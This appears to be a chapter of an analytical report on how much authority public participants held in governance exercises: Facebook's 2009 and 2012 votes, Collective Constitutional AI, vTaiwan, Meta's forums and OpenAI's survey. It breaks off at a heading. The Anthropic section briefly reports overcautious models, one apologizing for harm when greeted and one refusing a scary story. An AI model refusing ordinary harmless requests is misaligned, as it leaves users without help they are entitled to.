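Facebook held the first vote after an outcry over who controlled users' personal information. According to Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009), users could choose between the current terms of use and revised documents that incorporated a month of user comments. The result would bind the company only if 30 percent of active users, or 60 million people, voted. By the last morning, about 609,000 had voted. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, announced the company would adopt the new documents anyway, subject to an outside audit of the count. He also spoke of lowering the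 threshold.

The threshold was still 30 percent in 2012, when Facebook held two more votes on changes to its terms and its data policy. The June figures below come from Facebook's statement, reproduced in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. The December figures come from *Our Site Governance Vote* by Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president.

| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind | Users' choice | What Facebook did |
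|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 60 million | The new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | About 270 million | 87 percent for keeping the existing policies | Adopted the changes |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | About 300 million | 88 percent for keeping the existing policies | Adopted the changes |

Formally, Facebook users' authority was "direct above 30 percent turnout, advice below it". The entry for British Columbia's voters has the same form, but the province's threshold counted only people who voted, and its proposal fell about two points short. Facebook's threshold counted all active users, so someone who had never heard of the vote had the same effect as someone who wanted to leave the decision to the company. The highest turnout, in 2009, was about a hundredth of what the rule required. The company also decided who counted as "active", and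 DW reported criticism that its definition did not necessarily require a visit to facebook.com.

If votes are binding only above a turnout threshold that no vote comes near, participants' authority should be recorded as advice. An entry such as "Advice (direct only above 30 percent turnout, highest turnout about 0.3 percent)" is clumsy but won't mislead readers.

The three votes also show why a sponsor's adoption of what participants chose is weak evidence that they held authority. All three votes had the same rule and tiny turnout. Facebook followed the majority in 2009, when most voters wanted the documents that Facebook had drafted, and overrode it twice in 2012, when most voters opposed the company's proposals. Someone who had studied only the first vote could easily have concluded that users had real power.

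ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre" before its result was official. They suspected that Facebook wanted to look democratic to ward off criticism. The company's motives are hard to establish. It followed its stated rule and had outsiders audit the counts, but I would put more weight on the rule itself, which made a binding result practically impossible.

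One of Facebook's proposals in the December 2012 vote was to end such votes. Users voted to keep them, but Facebook ended them anyway. Schrage wrote that Facebook would keep inviting comments on its proposals. He credited comments and talks with regulators for clarifications to the new text, including its wording on sharing information with affiliated companies. The written comments were only advisory, but they seem to have changed more of the final text than the 589,141 votes did.

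This suggests a fifth question for the list, about who can withdraw the authority. British Columbia's promise was written into a statute that only the legislature could change, and only in public, while Facebook's was in its own policies, which it could rewrite whenever turnout was low.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues offer a finer scale, the Democracy Levels, designed for decisions about AI. They modeled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which track how much of the driving passes from a person to a machine. The Democracy Levels track how much power passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management, to a democratic process. Ovadya and colleagues illustrate each level with the same task, writing rules about how an AI system may try to persuade people.

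| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on AI persuasion | Nearest of Fung's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules | Education or communicative influence, if the public takes part at all |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Participants make recommendations, and the company interprets them when it writes the rules | Advice |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | Participants write the rules, and the company applies them as written unless it amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand | Between advice and cogoverning |
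| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company applies the participants' rules as written, unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible | Direct authority |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A binding process begins whenever an agreed condition arises, for example one tied to the deployment of a model | Direct authority |
| L5 | Also governs the processes themselves | Democratic processes control when and how the rules come up for revision, within a system of checks and balances | Direct authority, or cogoverning if several bodies share the power |

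The most useful distinction is between L1 and L2. Suppose participants want a chatbot never to flatter people into changing their vote. At L1, the company's staff can turn this into "avoid excessive flattery" and report that they listened. At L2, they have to apply the participants' wording as it stands or use the veto procedure. Fung's scale could call both "advice" because the company can still refuse, but asking what happens by default distinguishes them.

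L2 also overlaps with Fung's cogoverning level, depending on how wide the veto is. If management may reject a rule whenever it thinks best, the participants are giving advice that is adopted by default. If it may reject a rule only for breaking the law, for example, the participants hold most of the decision-making power. The Democracy Levels have no obvious place for a body like a Local School Council, where citizens and officials write the plan together, so neither scale fully contains the other.

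The Democracy Levels divide Fung's top position on authority into several levels. A company that promises to honor a single vote is at L3 and can decline to hold another. At L4 it must hold a vote whenever the agreed condition arises, and at L5 it no longer controls the voting rules alone. With enough turnout, Facebook's votes would have reached at least L3, but not L5, because the company could propose to abolish them. Recording both codes, such as "advice (L1)", takes little effort and makes AI exercises easier to compare with each other and with older forms of participation.

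### From a binding text to a model's behavior

When a town meeting votes to pay for a new school roof, anyone can check whether the school has one. It is harder to check whether an AI model follows a rule, because the developer must train the model to follow it, and training may succeed only partly.

Suppose a developer grants a citizens' assembly authority at L3, and the assembly adopts the rule that a chatbot must not use emotional pressure to change how somebody votes. The developer's staff still have to choose the example conversations for training, decide which of them count as emotional pressure, and settle how much the rule weighs against other aims, such as giving frank answers. They also have to write the tests and pick a pass mark. If the model breaks the rule in 1 of every 200 relevant conversations, and people have a million such conversations a day, there are 5,000 violations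 a day, and the assembly's text doesn't specify whether that counts as compliance.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find such choices at nearly every step of developing an AI system: whether to build it at all, which data to collect, how to label the data, which model design to use and what to train the system to aim for. They observe that a small number of people usually make these choices centrally, and argue that meaningful collective control has to cover all of them. They accept that the technical details of a model's design are typically too specialized for the public to decide directly, but think people can still have preferences about properties that depend on the design, such as environmental impact or how easily anyone can explain the system's decisions.

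Every law depends on officials to carry it out, and a city that votes for bicycle lanes may get bad ones. But it is much harder for the public to check how a developer carries out decisions about a chatbot. Residents can see the lanes, and in Chicago's beat meetings, as Fung describes them, residents could try a strategy with the police, watch what happened and change course. A chatbot's user sees only his or her own conversations, and the developer has nearly all the evidence about the rest.

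The exception for infeasible rules at L3 is therefore a bigger loophole for AI than for most decisions. If only the developer's own engineers can judge whether training a model to follow a rule is feasible, they have something close to a veto. It matters who runs the procedure for judging feasibility and whether outsiders can see the test results.

The recording sheet might therefore show that participants have direct authority over the written rules and none over training. To extend their authority to training, the sponsor would have to commit in advance to a test, a pass mark, an independent tester and a consequence for failure, such as delaying the release.

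### Commitments by AI developers

Public input exercises run by AI developers have mostly been advisory. Ovadya and colleagues placed both Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at L1 in 2025. They add that Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had decided in advance how it would edit and accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had committed to adopting them. A developer may have made such a commitment since then, and the questions above can be used to test any claim that it has.

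Their example of binding power at a technology company is the Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook. The Board rules on whether Meta handled particular posts correctly, and these rulings are at L4 because they are binding and regular. The Board also gives opinions on Meta's broader policies, but these are at L1 because they are not binding, so Meta keeps control over its rules. Meta did not design the Board to represent the public, so on the first axis it sits far from the Community Forums, which are meant to be representative but can only advise.

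A developer wary of binding itself permanently can make a commitment that expires. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a decision could bind a company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. An entry for such a process should include the expiry condition, just as the entry for Facebook's votes should include the turnout threshold.

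## Placing a Polis round: Anthropic's public constitution

Ovadya and colleagues placed Collective Constitutional AI at L1. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization that runs public input exercises on AI. About a thousand Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the most widely supported rules, going a step further than the Recursive Public pilot. The numbers below come from a post on Anthropic's website and a later paper by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), both titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. Huang and Siddarth worked for the Collective Intelligence Project, and their co-authors worked for Anthropic.

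### Recruitment and screening

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organizers relied on the company's demographic records, so they could not balance the sample by race. They had considered advertising on social media, recruiting through their own contacts, and starting from groups such as Black in AI, but chose a population sample as a reasonable and manageable first step.

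Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news articles about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. However, the filter excluded people who knew what ChatGPT was but hadn't talked about it recently, and they may well want different things from a chatbot.

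### Seed statements, submissions and votes

The organizers opened the round with 21 seed statements, seven of them adapted from the constitution that Anthropic's employees had written for Claude (the "Standard constitution" in both documents). They also included some deliberately controversial statements, such as one that put the common good above individual preferences and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

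Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But the seeds seem to have mattered somewhat. Nine of the 21 reappear in the finished text, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine are among the seven adapted from Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic cites a public principle on freedom, equality and protection against discrimination as an example of overlap between the two constitutions, although the organizers had supplied it. Participants did support these statements with their votes, but some of the overlap came from the organizers.

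Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, and could stop after 40. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both documents give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 participants is about 38 each. The reported figure is probably a mistake, since 34 is the average number of votes per submitted statement.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria that the two organizations had set beforehand. It removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275, about a quarter of the total. Its staff kept some statements by rewriting them. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about users. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and a proposal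 to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Both were intelligible opinions about AI, but the organizers thought a constitution could not contain them.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups. Anthropic's chart puts 708 people in one and 386 in the other. These add up to more than the final 1,002 participants because the chart predates the removal of invalid participants.

### From votes to 75 principles

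The organizers ranked the 275 statements by Polis's score for agreement across groups. Scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. To decide how many statements to keep, the organizers counted 95 separate ideas in the Standard constitution and worked down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. The last statement they included scored 0.723. A statement would just about qualify with 85 percent agreement in each group, but not with 99 percent in one group and 72 percent in the other.

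The cutoff therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's document. Huang and colleagues explain that they hadn't changed the training method and feared it might fail with a text of a very different size. They acknowledge there was no "true" threshold, and that they could have kept every statement and weighted it by its score.

The cutoff was also less precise than it looks. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average, perhaps 50 from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an estimate of 85 percent agreement can easily be off by 10 points, so whether a statement near the cutoff was included depended partly on chance.

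Two people from each organization then merged similar statements and reworded the results by hand, which produced 75 principles (the Standard constitution has 58). Constitutional AI, the training method, needs instructions for comparing two answers, so each rule had to begin with something like "Choose the response that". This changed some meanings. Participants had approved "The AI should never provide misinformation", an absolute rule about what the AI tells people, but the finished principle is to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation", which compares intentions.

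Merging also lost the emphasis that came from repetition. Ten statements about objectivity and bias became four principles, although the number of people who raised the issue may have shown how much they cared about it. Anthropic said it was unsure whether this was the right choice.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the public largely agreed on how chatbots should behave. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. But many of the statements were hard to oppose, and the score removed most of the others. Neither of the two opposing seed statements about individual liberty and the common good won enough support across the groups. The remaining principles include choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues also list as a limitation that the constitution gives no guidance on conflicts between principles, which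 leaves the trade-offs to the model.

### Training and testing two models

Anthropic's staff trained one model on the public constitution and another on the Standard constitution. For each, a grader model compared pairs of answers to a fixed set of prompts. The models had the same size, data and settings, so any systematic difference between them should come from the constitutions.

The staff still made choices that no participant had voted on. They used the same prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts. The first versions they trained were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its harmful previous responses. The staff fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The public might have had views on how to balance safety against usefulness, but Anthropic settled that during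 training.

The staff compared the two models with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, a small model that Anthropic already offered to the public:

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), percent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K), percent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 (baseline) |
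| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 (baseline) |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and picked the better answer, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant differences. The paper also reports this result carelessly, labelling the rating "harmfulness" in its table and concluding in the text that people found the Standard model more helpful. The safest reading is that raters noticed little difference.

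The clearest result came from BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine categories tested, and less than Claude Instant in six. The reduction was especially large for disability, possibly because the public had asked for an AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small.

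Another test compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The public model resembled the public slightly less than the Standard model did, scoring 2 to 3 points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because the public model declined to give opinions more often. That is consistent with the participants' votes for an impartial chatbot, which would not necessarily share their opinions.

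None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues say so, and *C3AI* (2025) still described the question as open. The evidence on this point comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, and the Standard model declined to take a view. Asked for a very scary story, the Standard model told one and the public model refused, apparently because of a principle favoring the "least scary" response, which its supporters probably didn't mean to apply to fiction.

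### The three positions

The stages have these placements:

| Stage | Who decided | Participant selection | Communication and joint decision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, seeds, recruiting | Both organizations | Experts | Expertise | Direct |
| Adding and voting on statements | 1,002 participants | Open, targeted (paid quota panel, screened for knowledge of AI) | Expressing preferences; aggregation (organizers chose the cutoff) | Advice |
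| Moderating | Collective Intelligence Project | Experts | Expertise | Direct |
| Selecting and rewriting | Both organizations | Experts | Expertise | Direct |
| Training, testing and release | Anthropic | Experts | Expertise | Direct |

Only the voting row is open to serious dispute. Both Anthropic and Huang and colleagues call the participants a representative sample, which might suggest random selection, but they describe matching participants on four traits, not drawing them by lot from a list of the population. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) uses the weaker phrase "roughly representative". Anyone who codes a quota sample as random selection should at least add that the population was Americans who already followed the news about AI.

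Anthropic also called the exercise an online deliberation process, which would put it higher on the second axis, but Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate with one another might have produced a more reflective result. The aggregation code is better supported here than in many Polis rounds because participants knew they were voting on rules and a formula chose the statements that went into the constitution. But the organizers picked the formula and the cutoff, so someone could defend recording preference expression alone.

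Authority is harder to place. The instructions told participants they were voting on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". They also promised a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab and described a chatbot that many people would use. Read literally, this is close to direct authority over a product. At the time, however, Claude used a constitution written by Anthropic's employees, and the two models in the experiment were for research.

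The placement therefore depends on which action counts:

| Action | Link between the votes and the action | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Training the research model | Highly rated statements went in, after the organizers had moderated, selected and reworded them | Advice, adopted by default (just short of L2) |
| Changing the deployed Claude | Anthropic received the results and could use or ignore them | Advice (L1) |

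The participants had considerable power over the research model, since their votes determined most of the text Anthropic trained it on, but almost none over the product, so their classification depends on which one counts. Individual education seems a poor fit, although nothing obliged Anthropic to change Claude. Fung reserves that position for people who hardly expect to have influence, and these participants had been told to expect it. They also had little to learn from beyond a list of frequently asked questions and other people's short statements.

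*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) conflates the two actions when it takes the public model's equal or better performance as pointing toward a more democratic kind of alignment. The test scores support the claim that a developer can train on the public's rules without making the model worse, but they are not evidence that the public can make a developer do so.

### What became of the public constitution

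At least one of the 75 principles reached the product. In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the Collective Constitutional AI research. This is a real influence, and it is consistent with an advisory process, in which the sponsor chooses what to adopt.

Anthropic published a very different constitution on January 21, 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document written mainly for Claude. The document explains the reasons behind Anthropic's values, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports a shift from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles. The constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company uses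 it directly in training.

There is no sign that this document draws on the 2023 votes or on a later public round. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* traces its use in training to techniques the company adopted in 2023 with Constitutional AI, so the link it describes to that earlier work is the training method. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* names external experts and earlier versions of Claude as sources of outside input. Anthropic also says it published the text partly so that people could give useful feedback. On the cube, the drafting is done by experts, and the feedback comes from the diffuse public sphere, with communicative influence at most.

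### A Polis round for a government: ride-hailing in Taiwan

The vTaiwan consultation on Uber, which ran for four weeks in the summer of 2015, used the same software, but its questions were for a government. Its invitation, *UberX 自用車載客* (roughly, "UberX passenger service in private cars"), asked people to begin their statements with "I feel". It promised that the organizers would ask the transport ministry to respond, then decide whether to open the next stage of discussion. It said the purpose was to find distinct groups and common ground, not to count heads.

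The head count is uncertain. *Sorting a Public?*, by Moats and Tseng, who analyzed daily data from the platform, gives 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 comments. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants, and the *vTaiwan project (info) page* from g0v, the civic technology community that helped build vTaiwan, gives more than 4,000. The larger figures may include people who looked without voting. Moats and Tseng's numbers seem the best ones to record. Moats and Tseng also criticize the software's division of voters into two camps, since the comments suggested more nuanced positions.

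The points of agreement set the agenda for a public meeting on August 27, of which archive.tw (2015) has a transcript. Officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries attended, along with Uber, a large taxi company, the chairman of the Taipei taxi association and several academics. The transport ministry and Uber each had 15 minutes to respond to the results. Uber pointed to the 80 to 90 percent of voters who wanted new regulations. The ministry replied that Uber was running a transport business without a license, and that Taiwan's existing rules were the kind other countries were now moving toward. A participant pressed Uber to name the insurer behind its advertised coverage, and Uber agreed to show the policy to the office of the minister in charge.

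The process was advisory. One of the hosts called it "stage zero opinion collection", and the minister, Jaclyn Tsai, closed by saying that the views would help the government when it considered the policy. *vTaiwan*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the group behind Polis, reports that staff from the responsible agencies must take part in vTaiwan consultations. The agency still makes the decision.

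The consultation had much more influence than Anthropic's. Moats and Tseng report that the ministry revised several clauses of the relevant rules. According to Audrey Tang, who presented the Polis results at the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister, Uber became a registered taxi fleet that may not undercut the meter, while ordinary taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more at busy times. It is hard to say how much of this came from the Polis round. The ministry later held its own 60-day consultation on a regulation, and at the end of it Uber said in *Service Continues* that it had no plans to become a taxi operator.

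Taiwan's government consultation and Anthropic's exercise were both advisory, so they have the same level of authority. The changes to Taiwanese law belong in the influence column. The two Polis stages also used the same modes of communication. The clearest difference is in who took part. Anthropic's participants were paid members of the general public, chosen to fill quotas, and people with a stake in the company's decisions had no way to volunteer. In Taiwan, participants selected themselves, since anyone could join, and the meeting also brought in professional stakeholders. Anthropic's exercise had none. Tang described the legitimacy of the usual vTaiwan process as resting on all the domestic stakeholders showing up.

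The selection method could easily have affected the Taiwanese results. In its written analysis of the vote, Uber reported that 81 percent of people who had used its service agreed with a statement about safety, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't. Overall agreement would be about 58 percent if half the voters had used Uber, and about 43 percent if a fifth had. Without quotas, the share of voters who had used Uber depended on who heard about the consultation and cared enough to vote.

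## Placing deliberative polls and surveys on AI behavior

Fung places the deliberative poll on the cube himself, which makes his placement a useful standard for the AI cases. He treats such polls as a remedy for the illegitimacy that arises when officials and the public drift apart unintentionally. This happens easily with new issues that come up between elections, because officials have little idea what people think of them. According to Fung, a deliberative poll differs from a public hearing in that random selection makes the participants more representative, and briefings and moderated discussion help them develop their preferences rather than just express them. Participants can have the same authority as at a hearing, because they don't need formal power to correct a misunderstanding.

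A company deciding how its chatbots should behave is in a similar position, since the questions are new and nobody has voted on them. One would therefore expect a deliberative poll on AI to select participants at random, help them develop their preferences, and produce advice. Meta's forums match this on two of the cube's three axes.

### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

On the last weekend of October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how chatbots should treat their users. Meta chose the countries and ran the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads, and the Behavioral Insights Team, a company that applies behavioral research to policy. The Stanford researchers published the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues 2024). Each country deliberated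 separately in its own language, so Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four independent deliberations.

The agenda had 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. The proposals covered, for example, whether a chatbot may remember past conversations, imitate a human, say things that some people find offensive, or act as a romantic partner. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts.

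#### Recruitment

YouGov, a polling company, interviewed about 16,300 people from its online panels. A third of them said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these and assigned another 1,502 to a control group. Of those invited, 39 percent took part, or about 9 percent of everyone interviewed.

YouGov's panels are opt-in, so the survey is classified as "open, targeted (opt-in panel)" and not as Fung's random selection. Chang and colleagues, however, call the participants "highly representative" and say that the results generalize to each country's population, because YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education (and by race in the United States).

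Some evidence suggests that the weighting was not enough. Before the event, about 60 percent of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Huang and colleagues cite a figure that only 58 percent of Americans had even heard of ChatGPT seven months earlier. Use was growing quickly, and some people may have counted a shop's customer service bot as "similar", but the forum still seems to have attracted people who already liked the technology.

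This matters because American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to favor letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. If users made up 60 percent of the forum but 30 percent of the public, a 25-point gap would make the forum overstate support by 7.5 points. Weighting by age and education would probably remove only part of that error.

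#### What changed over the weekend

The largest changes concerned privacy and humanlike behavior. The table shows the percentage of participants in favor of four proposals before and after the event. The last column lists the countries where the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed significantly more than in the control group.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Changed more than control |
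|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 | Brazil, Spain, United States |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 | Spain |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 | Brazil, Spain, United States |
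| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 | Spain |

Much of the shift in opinion came from people who had no opinion at first. In the United States, support for letting users see and delete their history rose by 10.7 points, while the share answering "do not know" fell by 8.1 points and opposition fell by only 2.9. This fits the code "developing preferences", since many people were forming a view for the first time.

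However, participants learned less than one might hope, and the briefing materials evidently had uneven effects. The materials explained that a chatbot hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Afterwards, 60 percent of the Germans could pick the right definition, up from 39.5 percent, but only 33 percent of the Brazilians could.

#### The control group

The control group shows how much of this change would have happened without the forum. In Brazil, participants' average rating for using past conversations without informing the user fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose slightly, from 5.75 to 5.85. The difference between the two changes is about −1.15, the largest effect in the forum.

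Other changes look smaller when compared with the control group's. German participants' rating of chatbots that are as humanlike as possible without the user's knowledge fell from 2.76 to 2.07. But the control group's rating fell too, from 3.53 to 3.02, so most of the change can't be credited to the forum. In 30 of the 144 comparisons, which covered 36 proposals in four countries, participants changed significantly more or less than the control group. Chance alone would produce about seven such differences. The forum clearly had an effect, though on most proposals it was too small to detect.

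The control group may also not be comparable to the participants. Of the people assigned to the control group, 74 percent answered the second survey, while only 39 percent of those invited to the event attended, and people who give up a weekend may differ from people who fill in a form. In Germany, the two groups' ratings already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, when about two would be expected by chance. The largest gap was on using chatbots in any way, including for romance. German participants' average rating rose from 3.77 to 4.31, while the control group's stayed near 4.8. The forum may have caused the rise, as Chang and colleagues conclude, but a group whose first ratings are unusually low by chance also tends to rise without any intervention.

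#### Majorities that conflict

Participants rated each proposal separately and never had to reconcile their answers. By the end, 78 percent of Brazilian participants favored limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, and 64 percent favored letting users interact with chatbots in any way they want within the law. At least 42 percent must have favored both, though it is hard to see how one chatbot could follow both proposals.

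Among American participants, 55 percent wanted chatbots to draw on the perspectives of international organizations even when these conflict with local or national ones, while 64 percent wanted them to cite local media and national guidance even against the values of the company that made them. A group that had to agree on one text would have noticed the conflict and perhaps settled it. The forum left any such resolution to Meta's staff, so its decision code is "none", and any rule based on the results involved a further stage of technical expertise.

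On some questions, though, the separate ratings were more informative than an open discussion. Participants in the Recursive Public pilot struggled to agree on whether a chatbot's answers should depend on where people use it. Participants in Meta's forum rated two versions of a proposal that chatbots draw on the user's national organizations. Between 61 and 70 percent in each country approved of doing so unless the organizations' views were inconsistent with human rights or marginalized some groups. Without that condition, approval was between 30 and 44 percent, so the organizers could see how much the condition mattered.

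### What Meta promised and what it did

Before the forum, Meta said in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the method helps it consider diverse perspectives as it builds its products, and that the values companies give their models should reflect viewpoints from throughout society. This commits Meta to receiving opinions but not to following any of them, so the authority code is "advice (L1)", the same level that Ovadya and colleagues gave the Community Forums.

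When the results came out, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta's teams had been reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work. She did not announce any product changes. She also said Meta was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit. The forum had at most communicative influence on those groups, since none of them had promised anything.

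Broxmeyer's summary is a little more favorable to Meta than Stanford's data. She wrote that a majority accepted chatbots using past conversations as long as people are informed, and that agreement rose as a result of the deliberations. The table shows that support for that version rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. Support rose in all four countries only for the version that also let users see and delete their history, a condition her summary leaves out. She also wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 percent on some questions. The matching figure in Stanford's report is the German gain on the definition of hallucination, which is a change in knowledge. No national sample moved by more than about 16 points on any proposal.

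Meta later claimed more influence for the forum. Its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the results with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in the design of its generative AI products, including how far chatbots may be personalized and what they may remember. It links this to participants' preference for user controls and clear information about what data the chatbot uses. The claim is plausible, since chatbot memory was among the forum's main topics, but it would be stronger if Meta named a planned choice that the forum changed.

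Meta has been more specific about an earlier forum, on bullying in its virtual worlds. It says the forum played a direct role in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to its tools for creators (Meta). The difference may be partly due to how Meta chooses topics. It looks for questions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", and it says public input can influence several decisions over time. A broad question suits a deliberation meant to guide long-term planning, but it makes the influence column of the recording sheet very hard to fill in because there is no single decision to compare with the result.

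Some of DemNext's criticisms apply to this forum, since Meta set the agenda, the input was advisory, and everything took place online. DemNext also objects to exercises that filter out people without knowledge of AI, but Meta's forum had no such filter. About 40 percent of its participants had never used a chatbot, and Meta says it helps participants with equipment, internet access and childcare where they need it.

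### The later forums

Meta and Stanford repeated the exercise in October 2024 with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. This time the subject was AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants discussed how agents should offer proactive, personalized experiences and how agents and users should interact. Meta concluded that the public in these countries broadly supports personalized AI within certain limits. The forum has the same placement in the cube as its predecessor, though the code for selection is less certain. Meta says that polling firms recruit a representative sample for each forum, but this describes the intended result rather than how participants were selected.

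Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened the next exercise on agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and the Collective Intelligence Project advised them, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. DoorDash and Microsoft joined before the event. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States took part.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a page dated March 2026, summarizes the results. Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of them for complicated medical or financial ones. They were more open to agents acting independently if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted to tell the agent about it themselves rather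 than have it guess from their location or language. These preferences for information and control resemble the ones from 2023, which is mildly reassuring about the method, although some of the resemblance could come from how the same organizers write proposals.

The cross-industry forum belongs at the same point as Meta's own forums on the first two axes. Authority is harder to code because six companies received the results, and each could act on them or not. Meta describes the event as a consultation that helps companies understand what people expect. A company's use of the results counts as advice if it has undertaken to consider them, and as communicative influence if it only joined the discussion. A careful recording sheet would therefore have a separate row for each company in the last stages, and the entries might well differ. A common forum has the advantage over six separate ones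 that no single company controls the questions, though the companies together still do.

The Collective Intelligence Project also ran a related round of its Global Dialogues, which asked people how far they would trust agents. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says the project developed this round in close partnership with the forum. In the same month, Meta ran a separate forum on wearable devices with 550 people in India and the United States (Meta). One of its guiding questions was who should decide the rules for this technology, so participants could give an opinion on authority itself.

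### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 survey of public views used a less intensive process, in which participants did not discuss anything with one another. Its effect was more visible, however, because it led the company to revise parts of its Model Spec.

The communication code for OpenAI's survey is "expressing preferences". The decision code is "none", because OpenAI's staff made the comparison and decided which disagreements called for new wording. Selection is probably one of the two open positions, because an international survey of over 1,000 people almost has to rely on people who signed up somewhere. Whether quotas made it "targeted" is less certain. The authority code is "advice (L1)", as for Meta, because OpenAI could reject any change.

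OpenAI's entry in the influence column differs from Meta's. OpenAI asked about a written document, so the results could change a specific text, and anyone can compare the versions before and after. The company also made its changes where the public disagreed with it, which is better evidence of influence than a sponsor's announcement that the public supports its plans. This evidence is still weaker than it looks, because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on and may have chosen the ones that were easiest for it to accept.

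Discussion gave Meta's participants a chance to think, so their final answers are better evidence of what people want after considering the arguments. But a more thorough process doesn't give its participants more influence. Influence seems to have depended more on whether the sponsor was working on a specific document or decision.

### Taiwan's deliberations on AI

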